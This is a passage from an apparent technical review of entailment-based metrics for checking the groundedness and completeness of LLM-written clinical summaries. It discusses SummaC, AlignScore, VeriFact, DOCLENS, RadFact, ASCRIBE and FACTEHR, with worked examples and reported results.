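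The trained version uses the whole column instead of only its highest value. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into 50 equal bands and counts how many source sentences have values in each. The summary sentence's score is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by a learned weight. Laban and colleagues learned the 50 weights from 10,000 examples, in which software had introduced errors into some of the summaries. Because the score no longer depends on one value, a single mistake by the entailment model affects it less. On six sets of news summaries, the trained version had an average balanced accuracy of 74.4%, compared with 72.1% for the zero-shot version. However, a reviewer can't easily trace a low score from the trained version to a particular source sentence.

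With one of the entailment models in the study, the zero-shot version's accuracy was 56.4% when both texts were whole and 70.3% when both were split into sentences. Splitting only the article gave 58.7%, probably because a single sentence rarely entails a whole summary. Swapping the roles of premise and hypothesis creates a similar problem, since the premise then contains too little to support the hypothesis.

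Laban and colleagues also compared ways of combining the column scores. Averaging them gave the 72.1% above, while taking the minimum gave 68.8%. Schuster and colleagues later found the minimum slightly better than the mean on the same benchmark, after improving the individual sentence scores. This is consistent with the idea that the minimum works well only when false alarms are rare. But most of these summaries had three sentences or fewer, so neither result is strong evidence of how the two methods would compare on a discharge summary with 40 claims.

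AlignScore, from 2023, keeps the zero-shot rule but uses longer premises. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (Wang, Kulkarni and Qi, 2024) describes how the method splits the source into chunks of about 350 tokens and the generated text into sentences. AlignScore then scores each sentence against every chunk, keeps the highest score for each sentence and averages these. An average discharge summary in Munnangi and colleagues' data would make about seven chunks. Several neighbouring sentences in a chunk can support a claim together.

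The model behind AlignScore was trained on 4.7 million examples of seven kinds of task, including question answering and paraphrase, but small changes in wording can still lead to wrong scores. Wang and colleagues found that changing "2,000 ft" to "2000 ft" in a correct claim lowered its score from 0.98 to 0.02. If the same happens with drug doses, a summary could score low just because it has "1000 mg" where the notes have "1,000 mg".

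Some evaluations still accept a claim if any one piece of the source supports it. Dua and colleagues use an LLM judge instead of an entailment model, but when the notes are too long for one prompt, they count a fact as supported only if at least one chunk fully supports it.

### When the support is spread over several notes

Suppose Monday's note lists a patient's creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, as 0.9, Thursday's lists it as 1.6, and the summary includes the claim "Creatinine rose". Neither note entails the claim alone, because Monday's has no later value and the 1.6 in Thursday's could be the patient's usual level or even an improvement. A model might give the claim an entailment probability of 0.10 with Monday's note as the premise, 0.20 with Thursday's, and 0.95 with both. A method that keeps only the highest single-passage score would give the claim 0.20 and count a correct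 statement as a hallucination.

Longer chunks solve this only if both values are in the same chunk, which is unlikely when the notes are days apart. SummaC's trained version doesn't solve it either, because it counts scores without checking whether two sentences together support a claim. Laban and colleagues acknowledge that their method may fail when a summary sentence merges several source sentences. The problem is probably worse in medicine, where a good summary describes trends and connects events over a whole hospital stay. A summary that only copied sentences from the notes would avoid the penalty.

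*Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation* (Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker that uses fixed rules for numbers, negation and time instead of an entailment model or an LLM. The checker probably has the same difficulty, because it splits the summary and the record into short statements and compares them one to one. "Creatinine rose" can then pass only if some statement in the record already mentions the rise.

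The obvious remedy is to put several passages into one premise. In Xie and colleagues' setup, the LLM cites source sentences after each statement it writes, and the judge decides whether the cited sentences together entail the statement. They also check for unnecessary citations. A citation counts as useful if it supports the statement alone, or if removing it leaves the statement unsupported. Both creatinine values pass this check because the claim needs both.

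Combining passages may not be enough. In an example from Liu, Ni and colleagues, the evidence for the claim "Creatinine improved after fluids" includes both fluids and creatinine values but doesn't establish the trend. They label the claim "Not Addressed", their equivalent of neutral. To support such a claim, the premise must show when the patient received the fluids and when each blood test took place. If the software drops the dates when it extracts the values, the judge can't determine whether creatinine rose or fell.

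Sentences taken out of context can also seem to support a false claim. Adams, Zucker and Elhadad (2023), in *A Meta-Evaluation of Faithfulness Metrics for Long-Form Hospital-Course Summarization*, had clinicians mark errors in 29 LLM-written summaries. One summary said that a Foley catheter, which stays in the bladder, immediately drained 500 cc, but according to the notes, the 500 cc came from a different catheter. A premise that combined a sentence about the Foley catheter with one about the 500 cc could easily seem to support the error.

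### Choosing passages from a whole record

When the source is a patient's whole record, the checker has to find the relevant passages first. The simplest methods look for shared words. One method that Adams and colleagues tested adds source sentences one at a time, choosing each for how much it adds to the overlap with the claim. This keeps the premise short but could fail on a claim like "Creatinine rose", which takes two values to check. Once the method has picked one sentence with the word "creatinine", a second adds no new overlap, so the premise may leave out the other value. Another of their methods selects every sentence that shares a medical concept with the claim. That would include both values, but also every other creatinine result in the record.

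VeriFact, a system from Stanford, uses a more elaborate search. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, tested it on accounts of hospital stays for 100 patients, some written by clinicians and some by an LLM. It works as follows:

1. Software splits the patient's notes into sentences or single facts and stores them in a database, along with the date and type of each note. It splits the text under review in the same way.
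2. For each claim, the system searches the database for facts with a similar meaning. It does this by comparing lists of numbers, called embeddings, that a language model produces for each text.
3. A parallel search looks for facts that share words with the claim. The system merges the two sets of results and removes exact duplicates, which are common because clinicians copy and paste text between notes.
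4. A second model reads the claim together with each fact found and ranks the facts by relevance.
5. The system passes the top 5, 10, 25 or 50 facts, depending on the setting, to an LLM judge. The judge labels the claim "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Not Addressed" and gives a reason.

The judge receives all the selected facts at once, so several facts can together support a claim. The best versions of the system retrieved 50 facts and searched the whole record instead of only the current hospital stay. The final report gives the share of claims with each label. In one example, the report lists 27 of 30 claims as supported, a fact precision of 0.9.

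The labels are based only on the facts that the search retrieved. In the same example, the system marked the patient's vomiting as "Not Addressed" because none of those facts mentioned it. The LLM may have invented the vomiting, or the search may have missed a mention of it. A reviewer would have to search the record again to find out which.

The database also needs to exclude the text under review and any copies of it, or a claim could be checked against itself. For this reason, Chung and colleagues left out the discharge summary for the stay in question, and Liu, Ni and colleagues removed discharge summaries from their checker's evidence.

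A sentence can closely resemble a claim without supporting or contradicting it. Schuster and colleagues therefore used the entailment model itself to search legal contracts, ranking sentences by how strongly they entailed or contradicted each claim. At 80% recall, this method had a precision of 41%, compared with 31% for the best similarity-based method. However, it requires one model pass for each claim-sentence pair. With about 580 sentences per hospital stay, as in the data that Lin and colleagues studied, a 40-claim summary would need about 23,000 passes.

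### When a later note overturns the claim

Taking the best single passage can also make a false claim look supported. Suppose a summary of the record in the earlier example says "The patient has pneumonia". That record contains a note about doxycycline for pneumonia, followed by a CT scan that rules pneumonia out. The claim might score 0.97 against the note and 0.01 against the CT result. The best-passage rule keeps the 0.97, so the claim passes.

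Adding passages can't correct this, because it can raise the maximum score but never lower it. A longer record is more likely to contain an outdated sentence that supports a claim that is no longer true.

Adams and colleagues give the example of a summary with an outdated lab result. If the checker retrieves only that result, the claim looks correct, and only the full sequence of results shows that it is out of date. One summary in their study included the recommendation "Rest - as per assessment", which the LLM had copied word for word from an earlier note. By discharge the patient was gravely ill, and the clinicians marked the statement as a critical error.

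One solution is to search for evidence against the claim as well as for it. Schuster and colleagues select the passages that most strongly entail the claim and those that most strongly contradict it, and join them into one premise. They run the model again on this premise, once with the supporting passages first and once with the contradicting passages first, and average the results. With five passages of each kind, this raised the F1 score for detecting contradictions in contracts from 0.26 to 0.40, and the score for entailment from 0.57 to 0.65. Averaging over both orders makes sense for a contract, where all the clauses apply at once. In a patient's record, the order of the entries shows which statement is the latest, so reordered passages would need dates.

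A judge may not use dates well even when it has them. VeriFact can list the retrieved facts by date or by relevance, and Chung and colleagues found no clear advantage for either. They suggest that the judge was insensitive to the order and to the time information. They also warn that retrieval can still return an error from an older note after a clinician has corrected it.

A separate check for outdated information may work better. *SentryLine* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about cancer care from documents that change over time. One component checks whether the documents support an answer, and another checks whether the information is still current. With DeepSeek as the underlying model, removing the second component raised the share of incorrect answers to one set of questions from 5.6% to 26.4%. Keeping it lowered the share of fully correct answers by 8.3 percentage points,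 a tradeoff the researchers accept because an outdated recommendation could do more harm than a cautious answer.

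## How is relevance scored by reversing the two roles?

To score relevance, a program reverses the roles used for groundedness. The generated text becomes the premise, and each sentence or fact in the source notes becomes a hypothesis. A source sentence passes if someone who had read only the generated text could infer it. Fact recall is the share of source sentences that pass:

R = (number of source sentences that the generated text entails) ÷ (number of source sentences)

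### The worked example in reverse

With the four-sentence summary as the premise, the five source sentences get these labels:

| Hypothesis | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| S1: Admitted with pneumonia. | Entailment | G1 gives the same information. |
| S2: Allergic to penicillin. | Neutral | The summary doesn't mention allergies. |
| S3: Given doxycycline 100 mg daily. | Neutral | G2 names the drug but not the dose or frequency. |
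| S4: No chest pain. | Contradiction | G3 claims the opposite. |
| S5: Repeat chest X-ray in six weeks. | Entailment | G4 gives the same information. |

Only S1 and S5 pass, so R = 2/5 = 0.40. The missing allergy, which has no effect on fact precision, now lowers the score, but no more than the missing dose does.

The premise is now a short summary instead of a long record, so it usually fits in the model's input without searching for passages. However, a long record supplies hundreds of hypotheses to test.

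With a yes/no label, S3 gets no credit, even though the summary names the right drug. Lin and colleagues use three levels. A source sentence gets a 2 if the summary states the same fact, a 1 if the sentence supports a claim in the summary but adds a value, time or method, and a 0 if it supports no claim. S3 would get a 1. People find the middle level hard to apply. When two clinicians labelled the same 300 sentences, they disagreed on 57, and 33 of those disagreements were between a 0 and a 1.

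### Giving important facts more weight

Weighted fact recall lets some sentences count more than others:

R_w = (sum of the weights of the entailed sentences) ÷ (sum of all the weights)

If the penicillin allergy has a weight of 3 and the other four sentences each have a weight of 1, R_w = 2/7, or about 0.29. The weights also affect how much each revision to the summary improves the score. Adding either the allergy or the full doxycycline dose would raise R from 0.40 to 0.60, but R_w would rise to 5/7 (0.71) with the allergy and only 3/7 (0.43) with the dose.

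Munnangi and colleagues weight each sentence by their estimate of how many facts it contains, not by its clinical importance, and give fragments such as stray units a weight of zero. If S3 counts as three facts (drug, dose and frequency) and the other sentences as one each, R_w is 2/7 again. This time the score is low because of the missing dose, and the allergy has the same weight as the chest pain.

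A high weight also matters less in a longer record. Suppose the notes contain 40 facts and a summary covers all of them except the allergy. With a weight of 3 for the allergy, R_w is still 39/42, or 0.93. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review of grading methods, argues that completeness can't be a simple proportion for this reason. It cites a study in which LLMs covered most low-stakes administrative or communication items but often left out safety-critical ones, such as warnings about contraindicated treatments. The review recommends capping the score for any safety-critical omission, however much else the text covers. A cap of 0.5, for example, would lower this summary's score from 0.93 to 0.5.

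### Combining precision and recall

Many studies combine fact precision and fact recall into an F1 score, their harmonic mean. For the worked example, where P = 0.75 and R = 0.40:

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R) = 0.60 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 0.52

This number doesn't show whether the summary's main problem is unsupported claims or omissions. A summary with P = 0.40 and R = 0.75 would have the same F1, although the notes would not support most of its claims. F1 also gives little idea of which correction matters most:

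| Change to the summary | P | R | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Delete G3 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Add the dose and frequency to G2 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Add a sentence about the penicillin allergy | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Change G3 to "The patient had no chest pain" | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Correcting G3 helps most because the false statement counts twice, once as an unsupported claim and once as the loss of S4. Adding the allergy improves F1 only slightly more than adding the dose, and only because the allergy takes a new sentence, which adds a supported claim. Reporting P and R separately avoids the double counting but still gives the allergy little more credit than the dose.

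### Why recall over a whole record rewards copying

The main objection to fact recall is that a good summary leaves out most of its source. An LLM that copied all five source sentences would get a perfect R. It would also get a perfect P, because the source entails its own sentences, so F1 does not penalize copying.

But a good clinician would get a very low score. In Lin and colleagues' records, only 5.9% of source sentences appear directly in the clinicians' own accounts, so fact recall would be about 0.06.

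The right amount to leave out also depends on the type of text. In *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation*, Hossain, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared two sets of visit notes with the conversations they summarized. In real rehabilitation sessions, therapists wrote about one word for every 13 spoken. In a public set of simulated consultations, mostly in general medicine, the notes were about 40% as long as the conversations. A recall of 0.3 over everything said might therefore be too high for the rehabilitation notes and too low for the simulated ones.

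Some experimental evidence suggests that comparing a text with its source favours copying. In *A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs related to Clinical Course*, Soni and Demner-Fushman (2025) matched 134 questions from patients with excerpts from hospital notes. On 100 of these, they tested LLMs and a program that copied the note sentences most similar to the question until it reached 75 words. The program scored lower than the LLMs when they compared the answers with ones written by clinicians, but highest when they compared them with the question and the most important note sentences. They attribute this to their metrics, most of which reward shared words. An entailment score would give more credit for paraphrases, but it would still give full marks for a copied sentence.

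The objection doesn't apply to texts that should reproduce everything in their source. Munnangi and colleagues use fact recall to check lists of facts that LLMs extract from a note, and such a list should cover the whole note. NHS England's synthetic notes should likewise include every vital detail of a short event description. For a summary, someone has to choose which facts it should cover.

### Using a clinician's text as the reference

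One way to choose the facts is to take them from a text that a clinician wrote for the same patient. In DOCLENS, Xie and colleagues use GPT-4 to split this reference text into claims, then measure the share that the generated text entails. They call this share claim recall and use it to measure completeness.

Suppose a clinician summarises the example as "Pneumonia, treated with doxycycline. Allergic to penicillin. Repeat chest X-ray in six weeks." The clinician's summary contains four claims, and the generated summary entails all but the allergy, so claim recall is 0.75. The missing dose no longer lowers the score, because the clinician left it out too.

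DOCLENS has two other measures, each with a different premise:

| Measure | Premise | Hypothesis | What a low score means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Generated text | Each claim in the clinician's text | The generated text leaves out facts that the clinician included. |
| Conciseness | Clinician's text | Each claim in the generated text | The generated text has claims that are false or that the clinician left out. |
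| Attribution | Source sentences that the LLM cites | Each statement in the generated text | The cited sentences do not support the statements. |

An LLM that copied the whole record would score well on completeness but poorly on conciseness. A true statement can also fail on conciseness. If the LLM corrected G3 to "The patient had no chest pain" and cited S4, the statement would pass on attribution but fail on conciseness, because the clinician's summary doesn't mention chest pain.

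### Scoring both directions in radiology

Radiology researchers were scoring both directions by 2020. Their systems write a report directly from a chest X-ray, without source notes to use as a premise, so the radiologist's report is used instead. In *Improving Factual Completeness and Consistency of Image-to-Text Radiology Report Generation*, Miura, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained one of these systems with a reward based on the disease and anatomy terms in the generated report and the radiologist's report.

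The reward works as follows:

1. For each term in the generated report, software takes the sentence that contains it and finds the most similar sentence in the radiologist's report.
2. An entailment model labels the pair, with the radiologist's sentence as the premise and the generated sentence as the hypothesis.
3. The term counts as correct if the label is entailment. It also counts if it appears in both reports and the label is not contradiction.
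4. The share of correct terms is the precision. The software then swaps the two reports and repeats the process to get the recall.
5. The reward is the F1 score of the two.

A simpler version of the reward only checked whether the terms matched. It would reward a generated report of a growing left pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) even when the radiologist had written that there was none, because both reports contain "pleural" and "effusion". The entailment model rejects this match as a contradiction.

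Miura and colleagues compared the two rewards by measuring how accurately the trained systems reported five common findings. Adding the entailment model raised precision from 46.3% to 50.3% and lowered recall from 73.2% to 65.1%. F1 was 56.7% with both rewards, so F1 alone does not show that the system trained with the entailment model reported fewer findings that weren't there but missed more that were.

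The method runs in both directions, so the entailment model has to work in both. Two experts labelled 480 pairs of radiology sentences, then labelled them again with the premise and hypothesis swapped. The researchers kept half of these for testing, and a model trained only on MedNLI labelled 53.3% of that half correctly. Adding 6,000 automatically labelled radiology pairs to the training data raised this to 77.8%.

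*MAIRA-2* (Bannur, Bouzid and colleagues, 2024) compares whole sentences instead of terms. Its metric, RadFact, uses an LLM to judge entailment in both directions. Logical precision is the share of generated sentences that the radiologist's report entails, and logical recall is the share of the radiologist's sentences that the generated report entails. The paper's own report-writing model scored 52.9% for precision and 48.2% for recall on a public set of X-rays.

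One of their examples pairs "There is persistent consolidation in the left lung base" with "Left basilar consolidation is present". If the radiologist wrote the first sentence and the model wrote the second, the model would get credit for precision but not recall, because its sentence omits that the consolidation is persistent.

RadFact's recall also depends on a step before scoring, in which GPT-4 rewrites each report as a list of single findings and removes clinical interpretation, leaving only what is visible on the X-ray. Bannur and colleagues found that this step removed more than 96% of the mentions of pneumonia, which radiologists often describe as a possible explanation for an opacity. A generated report could therefore leave out most suspected pneumonias without losing any recall.

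### When the reference is a poor guide

A clinician's text can contain facts that were missing from the LLM's input. Hossain and colleagues had five LLMs judge whether the transcripts of 45 rehabilitation sessions supported the claims in the therapists' notes. For 475 of the 862 claims, a majority of the LLMs found no support. For example, therapists write about how a patient walks, which they see but may never mention aloud.

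Notes written by one LLM, Qwen3-235B, covered 64.1% of the claims that the transcripts supported and 17.3% of those they did not. Its overall recall of about 39% therefore greatly understates how well it summarised the conversations.

The reference can also leave out true facts. A report by the MAIRA-2 model mentioned a breastbone deformity that was visible on the side-view X-ray but missing from the radiologist's report. RadFact would count the mention as an error.

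Hossain and colleagues had the same problem when they tried to make notes more complete. Their method lists medical concepts from the transcript that are missing from a draft and has an LLM add them. This raised recall against the therapists' notes for every LLM they tested. But average precision fell from 26.3% to 22.0% and F1 from 26.8% to 25.4%, even though the transcripts supported 75% of the 4,703 added claims they checked.

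It isn't clear whether the longer notes were better. The therapists may have left out the added facts because they were short of time or because the facts weren't important. Hossain and colleagues point out that recall rose mainly for claims that the transcript supported, so the gain didn't come only from chance matches in a longer text. But copying more of the transcript at random would probably have produced the same pattern.

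A second check can separate extra information from invented information. In *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026), an LLM first compares the facts in an answer with a reference answer. If the reference doesn't support a fact, the evaluation checks it against the patient's record. A fact supported by the record still lowers precision but counts as faithful.

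### Choosing the facts that matter

Clinicians can also mark the important facts in the source, so nobody has to write a reference text. For Soni and Demner-Fushman's dataset, annotators labelled each sentence in a note excerpt as essential to answering the patient's question, supplementary or not relevant. The average excerpt had 25.7 sentences, of which 6.6 were essential. Recall measured only on essential sentences would therefore ignore about three-quarters of the average excerpt.

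These labels depend on who assigns them. Clinicians who reviewed the first set kept 77.1% of the labels, and a second reviewer kept 84.7% of the revised ones. In both rounds, the most common change was from essential to supplementary.

Kalavantavanich, Ponarchar and colleagues (2026), in *ASCRIBE*, have an LLM choose the facts instead. They study notes written from conversations at Thai outpatient clinics. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracts facts from each transcript and assigns them to six levels, which the researchers designed with physicians:

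- Diagnosis-impacting: symptoms, examination findings and test results.
- Treatment-impacting: medicines, procedures and follow-up plans.
- Required: information that clinical standards demand whatever the complaint, such as drug allergies and smoking.
- Follow-up-relevant: details that may help at the next visit, such as advice and referrals.
- Future-reference: background such as unrelated family history.
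- Irrelevant: repetition, vague complaints and administrative details.

GPT-5.4-mini then uses the DOCLENS prompt to judge whether the generated note entails each fact. ClaimEntailment is the share of all facts, including irrelevant ones, that are judged to be entailed. CE-Impact is the same share among only the facts in the first three levels, which makes it a weighted recall where important facts have a weight of 1 and the rest 0.

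CE-Impact doesn't distinguish between facts within the first three levels. All five source sentences in the worked example would probably fall into these levels, so the penicillin allergy would count the same as the absence of chest pain, and ClaimEntailment and CE-Impact would both be 0.40.

Kalavantavanich and colleagues also developed a prompt that makes an LLM list the facts and their levels before it writes the note. The table shows results for 44 real consultations. The last column is a groundedness score, the share of statements in the note that the transcript supports.

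| Model and prompt | ClaimEntailment | CE-Impact | Supported statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, standard prompt | 51.6% | 58.8% | 86.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, ASCRIBE prompt | 58.4% | 67.9% | 89.2% |
| GPT-5.4, standard prompt | 55.7% | 64.3% | 92.5% |
| GPT-5.4, ASCRIBE prompt | 62.6% | 74.6% | 98.3% |

CE-Impact is higher than ClaimEntailment in every row, so the LLMs were more likely to leave out unimportant facts than important ones. But even the best notes in the table omitted about a quarter of the important facts, which their groundedness score of 98.3% doesn't reflect.

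The recall figures may be slightly too low because the judge was strict. In a test on 571 facts, it accepted only 82% of those that a physician thought the notes entailed, and it rarely accepted any that the physician rejected. Errors in extracting the facts could instead make the figures too high. Gemini missed or only partly captured about 8% of the facts on a physician's list, and a note can omit a fact that is missing from Gemini's list without lowering its recall.

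### Separating importance from coverage

Entailment can judge only whether a summary contains a fact (coverage), so some systems use a separate method to decide whether the fact belongs there (salience). *CARE* (2026) gives an LLM written definitions of importance. For example, clinically meaningful context that a summary could omit is "relevant" but not "essential".

Lin and colleagues instead train a small model on summaries written by clinicians. For a new patient, the model predicts how likely a clinician would be to include each source sentence. An LLM then checks whether the generated summary covers the 100 highest-ranked sentences, and the system lists any uncovered sentences as possible omissions. This approximates a comparison with a clinician's summary when none exists yet.

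Two physicians reviewed the system's top ten suggestions for each of 25 summaries. At least one of them considered 56.4% of the suggestions to be meaningful omissions, compared with 33.2% when GPT-5-mini judged importance instead. However, both physicians considered only 28.4% of the system's suggestions and 6.8% of GPT-5-mini's to be meaningful omissions. The study doesn't show how many omissions the system missed, because measuring this would have required the physicians to read the full records.

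Whether a system flags the missing penicillin allergy can depend on how it defines importance. Lin and colleagues trained their model on the section of the discharge summary that describes the hospital stay. If clinicians usually list allergies in another section, the model may learn to treat them as unimportant. Lin and colleagues also describe MED-OMIT, an earlier method that weights each omitted fact by its effect on a simulated diagnosis. It would probably give the allergy little weight, because a penicillin allergy doesn't help explain a cough or fever. ASCRIBE would count the allergy because drug allergies are on its list of required information.

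### Checking what a published score measures

Papers don't always assign the roles as a score's name suggests. In *FActBench*, a test of whether LLM-generated medical text is factually correct, Afzal, Vladika and Matthes (2025) describe using the generated answer as the premise and a reference answer as the hypothesis, because a good answer should entail the reference. This measures how well the answer covers the reference, not whether a source supports the answer, so an invented heart attack would again go unnoticed.

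The paper's description isn't entirely consistent, because it also treats entailment as a sign that the original text supports a generated fact, which would require the opposite roles. If a fact fails the first check, a second check compares it with Wikipedia text, which the paper describes as the hypothesis. A short fact can hardly ever entail a whole passage, so the second check would accept few of the correct facts that failed the first.

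The results are consistent with this. When GPT-4o mini answered questions using supporting documents, the Wikipedia check raised its entailment score only from 77.7% to 78.2%, while the score from an LLM judge rose from 25.4% to 97.3%. But the entailment model rechecked only the facts it had labelled as contradictions, which could also explain the small change in its score.

Soni and Demner-Fushman use "factuality" for an F1 score that compares the note sentences an answer cites with the ones clinicians marked as essential. A completely true answer can still score badly if it leaves out essential evidence. Their "relevance" score measures how similar the answer is to a reference text.

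Two small edits to a generated text can show what an unfamiliar score measures. Adding an invented sentence should lower a groundedness score but not fact recall. Deleting a correct sentence about an important fact should lower fact recall, while a groundedness score may barely change.

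## How does splitting text into single facts change the scores?

Fact decomposition rewrites a text as a list of short statements, each containing one piece of information. A program, usually an LLM, does this before the entailment judge evaluates the text. This affects both fact precision and fact recall because it determines what counts as one claim, so the same summary can get a different score if a different program splits it.

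### One label for several facts

A sentence with several facts gets one all-or-nothing label because the whole hypothesis has to follow from the premise. Munnangi and colleagues, who built the FACTEHR dataset, give a radiology example. The source is "Left pleural effusion increased from prior scan", and the claim is that a CT scan shows the increase. The claim fails because the source includes the effusion and the increase but not the CT scan.

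S3 in the worked example, "Given doxycycline 100 mg daily", failed against the summary for the same reason. Splitting S3 changes recall and F1, although the summary stays the same:

| How S3 is split | Source facts entailed | R | F1 (with P = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not split | 2 of 5 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| "Given doxycycline" and "dose 100 mg daily" | 3 of 6 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Drug, dose and frequency | 3 of 7 | 0.43 | 0.55 |

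The first split raises recall because the drug now gets credit, but the second lowers it again because the missing dose and frequency count as two omissions. Giving S3 a weight of 3 without splitting it leads to a lower score, 2/7, because the sentence still fails as a whole.

Splitting G4 into "A repeat chest X-ray is due" and "The X-ray is due in six weeks" also changes fact precision, raising P from 3/4 to 4/5. If the LLM had instead combined G2 and G3 into "The patient was given doxycycline and had chest pain", only two of the three sentences would pass, and P would be 2/3. Splitting that sentence would bring P back to 3/4 and let a reviewer see which half is wrong.

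### What makes a good fact

Munnangi and colleagues asked reviewers to judge each fact on three criteria. Their examples use a note that reports no pneumothorax (air around the lung) and a left pleural effusion that has grown since the last scan.

- Correct: the fact accurately reflects the source. "There is a large pneumothorax" fails.
- Independent: a reader can understand the fact on its own. "It is left sided" fails.
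- Atomic: the fact can't be divided further. "Pleural effusion is left sided and increased from last scan" fails.

The list should also be complete. "No pneumothorax" and "There is a pleural effusion" are both correct, but they leave out the increase in the effusion.

Under the guidelines in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), annotators also mark redundant facts, which count the same information twice. If an LLM turned G3 into "The patient had chest pain" and "The patient reported pain in the chest", P would fall from 3/4 to 3/5 for a single error.

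Independence and atomicity can conflict. "Dose 100 mg daily" states only the dose, so a reader can't tell which drug it refers to. "The doxycycline dose was 100 mg daily" fixes this by repeating the drug's name, but a summary with the right dose and the wrong drug would then fail on both facts from S3 instead of one. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* favours independence. Its prompt requires every claim to have a subject, a predicate and an object, to avoid pronouns and to keep its full context.

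Teams also differ on what to leave out. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) prompts the LLM to skip headings, sentences about the document itself, and plans with no clinical content. "Follow up as needed" might therefore count as a claim in one study but not in another.

### How four LLMs split the same notes

FACTEHR measures how much LLMs differ when they split text into single facts. It uses 2,168 notes from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, the University of California, San Francisco, and Stanford: 750 procedure notes (500 of them radiology reports), 672 progress notes, 379 nursing notes and 367 discharge summaries. Munnangi and colleagues had four LLMs that were current in 2024 split the notes into 8,665 lists of facts, using a prompt with two worked examples by a medical expert.

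The researchers then made 987,266 entailment pairs, 491,663 for fact precision and 495,603 for fact recall. For both measures, the list of facts takes the place of the generated text, so the scores show how well a list reproduces its note, not how good a summary is.

The table shows the average number of facts per sentence of the original note:

| Model | Procedure notes | Nursing notes | Progress notes | Discharge summaries |
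|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.45 | 2.37 | 1.28 | 1.30 |
| o1-mini | 1.45 | 2.42 | 1.46 | 1.55 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 1.12 | 2.05 | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.89 | 1.58 | 0.73 | 0.60 |

On discharge summaries, o1-mini wrote 2.6 times as many facts per sentence as Llama 3. An average below one fact per sentence suggests that the LLM left out information. Llama 3 produced facts for only about 20% of the sentences in progress notes and discharge summaries.

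At their rates of facts per sentence, o1-mini would split a 40-sentence discharge summary into 62 facts and Llama 3 would split it into 24. If one fact is unsupported and both lists include it, fact precision is 0.98 for o1-mini's list and 0.96 for Llama 3's. If Llama 3 skips the sentence with the error, its list scores a perfect 1.

The LLMs' fact counts varied most for discharge summaries. For the median discharge summary, the standard deviation of the four counts was 45% of their mean, compared with 37% for progress notes, 27% for procedure notes and 21% for nursing notes.

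### Accurate but incomplete lists

GPT-4o, which was also the judge, gave its own lists these scores:

| Note type | Fact precision | Fact recall | Weighted fact recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure notes | 98.5% | 78.7% | 92.4% |
| Nursing notes | 97.5% | 88.9% | 92.2% |
| Progress notes | 97.4% | 78.1% | 85.2% |
| Discharge summaries | 97.0% | 79.0% | 86.9% |

The extracted facts were nearly always accurate, but the lists left out many of the facts in the text. The weaker models left out more. On procedure notes, Gemini had a precision of 95.9% and a recall of 64.2%, while Llama 3 had a precision of 84.2% and a recall of 49.4%.

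Some of the lost recall comes from the software that divides notes into sentences. In procedure notes, 9% of the "sentences" were junk, such as stray punctuation, and another 6% were fragments. Weighted recall excludes these, which probably explains much of the rise from 78.7% to 92.4%. Weighting also changes which model has the higher F1 on procedure notes. GPT-4o is slightly ahead of o1-mini without weights (86.5% and 86.2%) and slightly behind with them (95.0% and 95.4%).

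The weights may also hide real omissions. Munnangi and colleagues estimate how many facts a sentence contains by matching each generated fact to the most similar sentence, so a sentence that the LLM skipped may get little weight. Weighting raised Llama 3's recall most on procedure notes, from 49.4% to 73.7%.

Experts also reviewed the lists for 20 randomly chosen notes, and found only one of 20 decompositions complete. Some lists of more than 200 facts still had gaps. The experts' ratings of individual facts were:

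| Model | Correct | Independent | Atomic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 88% | 88% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 96% | 94% | 81% |
| Llama 3 8B | 45% | 95% | 74% |

The written instructions may have made these criteria hard to tell apart. They define an independent fact as one that makes sense on its own, but the scoring rule below that definition repeats the wording used for correctness.

The experts rated only 45% of Llama 3's facts as correct, while GPT-4o accepted about 84% of the facts Llama 3 produced from procedure and nursing notes. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the expert review was small and also covered longer notes, on which Llama 3 sometimes got stuck in endless loops. But an overly lenient judge would also produce such a gap.

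### How many unsupported claims did the judge catch?

Munnangi and colleagues chose GPT-4o as the judge because it had the highest F1 on four of the five sets of labelled pairs they tried. To check its answers on FACTEHR, they had clinical experts label 1,036 randomly chosen pairs. The seven annotators were two board-certified physicians, two residents, two medical students and a clinical researcher. Their agreement beyond chance, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.67 on 100 pairs with two sets of labels.

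GPT-4o accepted 96% of the pairs that the experts considered entailed (recall 0.96), and the experts agreed with 86% of the pairs it accepted (precision 0.86). Munnangi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o is a reasonable proxy for human judgement.

However, both figures describe the "entailed" label. The judge's specificity, the share of unsupported claims it catches, was only 64.7%. The published figures imply that about 313 of the 1,036 pairs were not entailed and that GPT-4o accepted about 110 of them. A judge that accepted every pair would catch no errors but still have a recall of 1, a precision of 0.70 and an F1 of 0.82.

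Low specificity also brings the scores of good and bad texts closer together. If GPT-4o made mistakes at these rates on every text, one with 80% supported claims would score about 84%, and one with 60% would score about 72%. The 20-point difference would shrink to about 12 points.

### Results with newer models

All four LLMs in FACTEHR are now old, so its results are better evidence that splitting varies than of how well current models split text. Kalavantavanich and colleagues used a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to extract 651 facts from 23 consultations. A physician compared these facts with a reference list and found that 83.9% matched, 5.5% had excess details and 10.6% had no counterpart. The facts with no counterpart may still be correct, because the reference list may have left them out.

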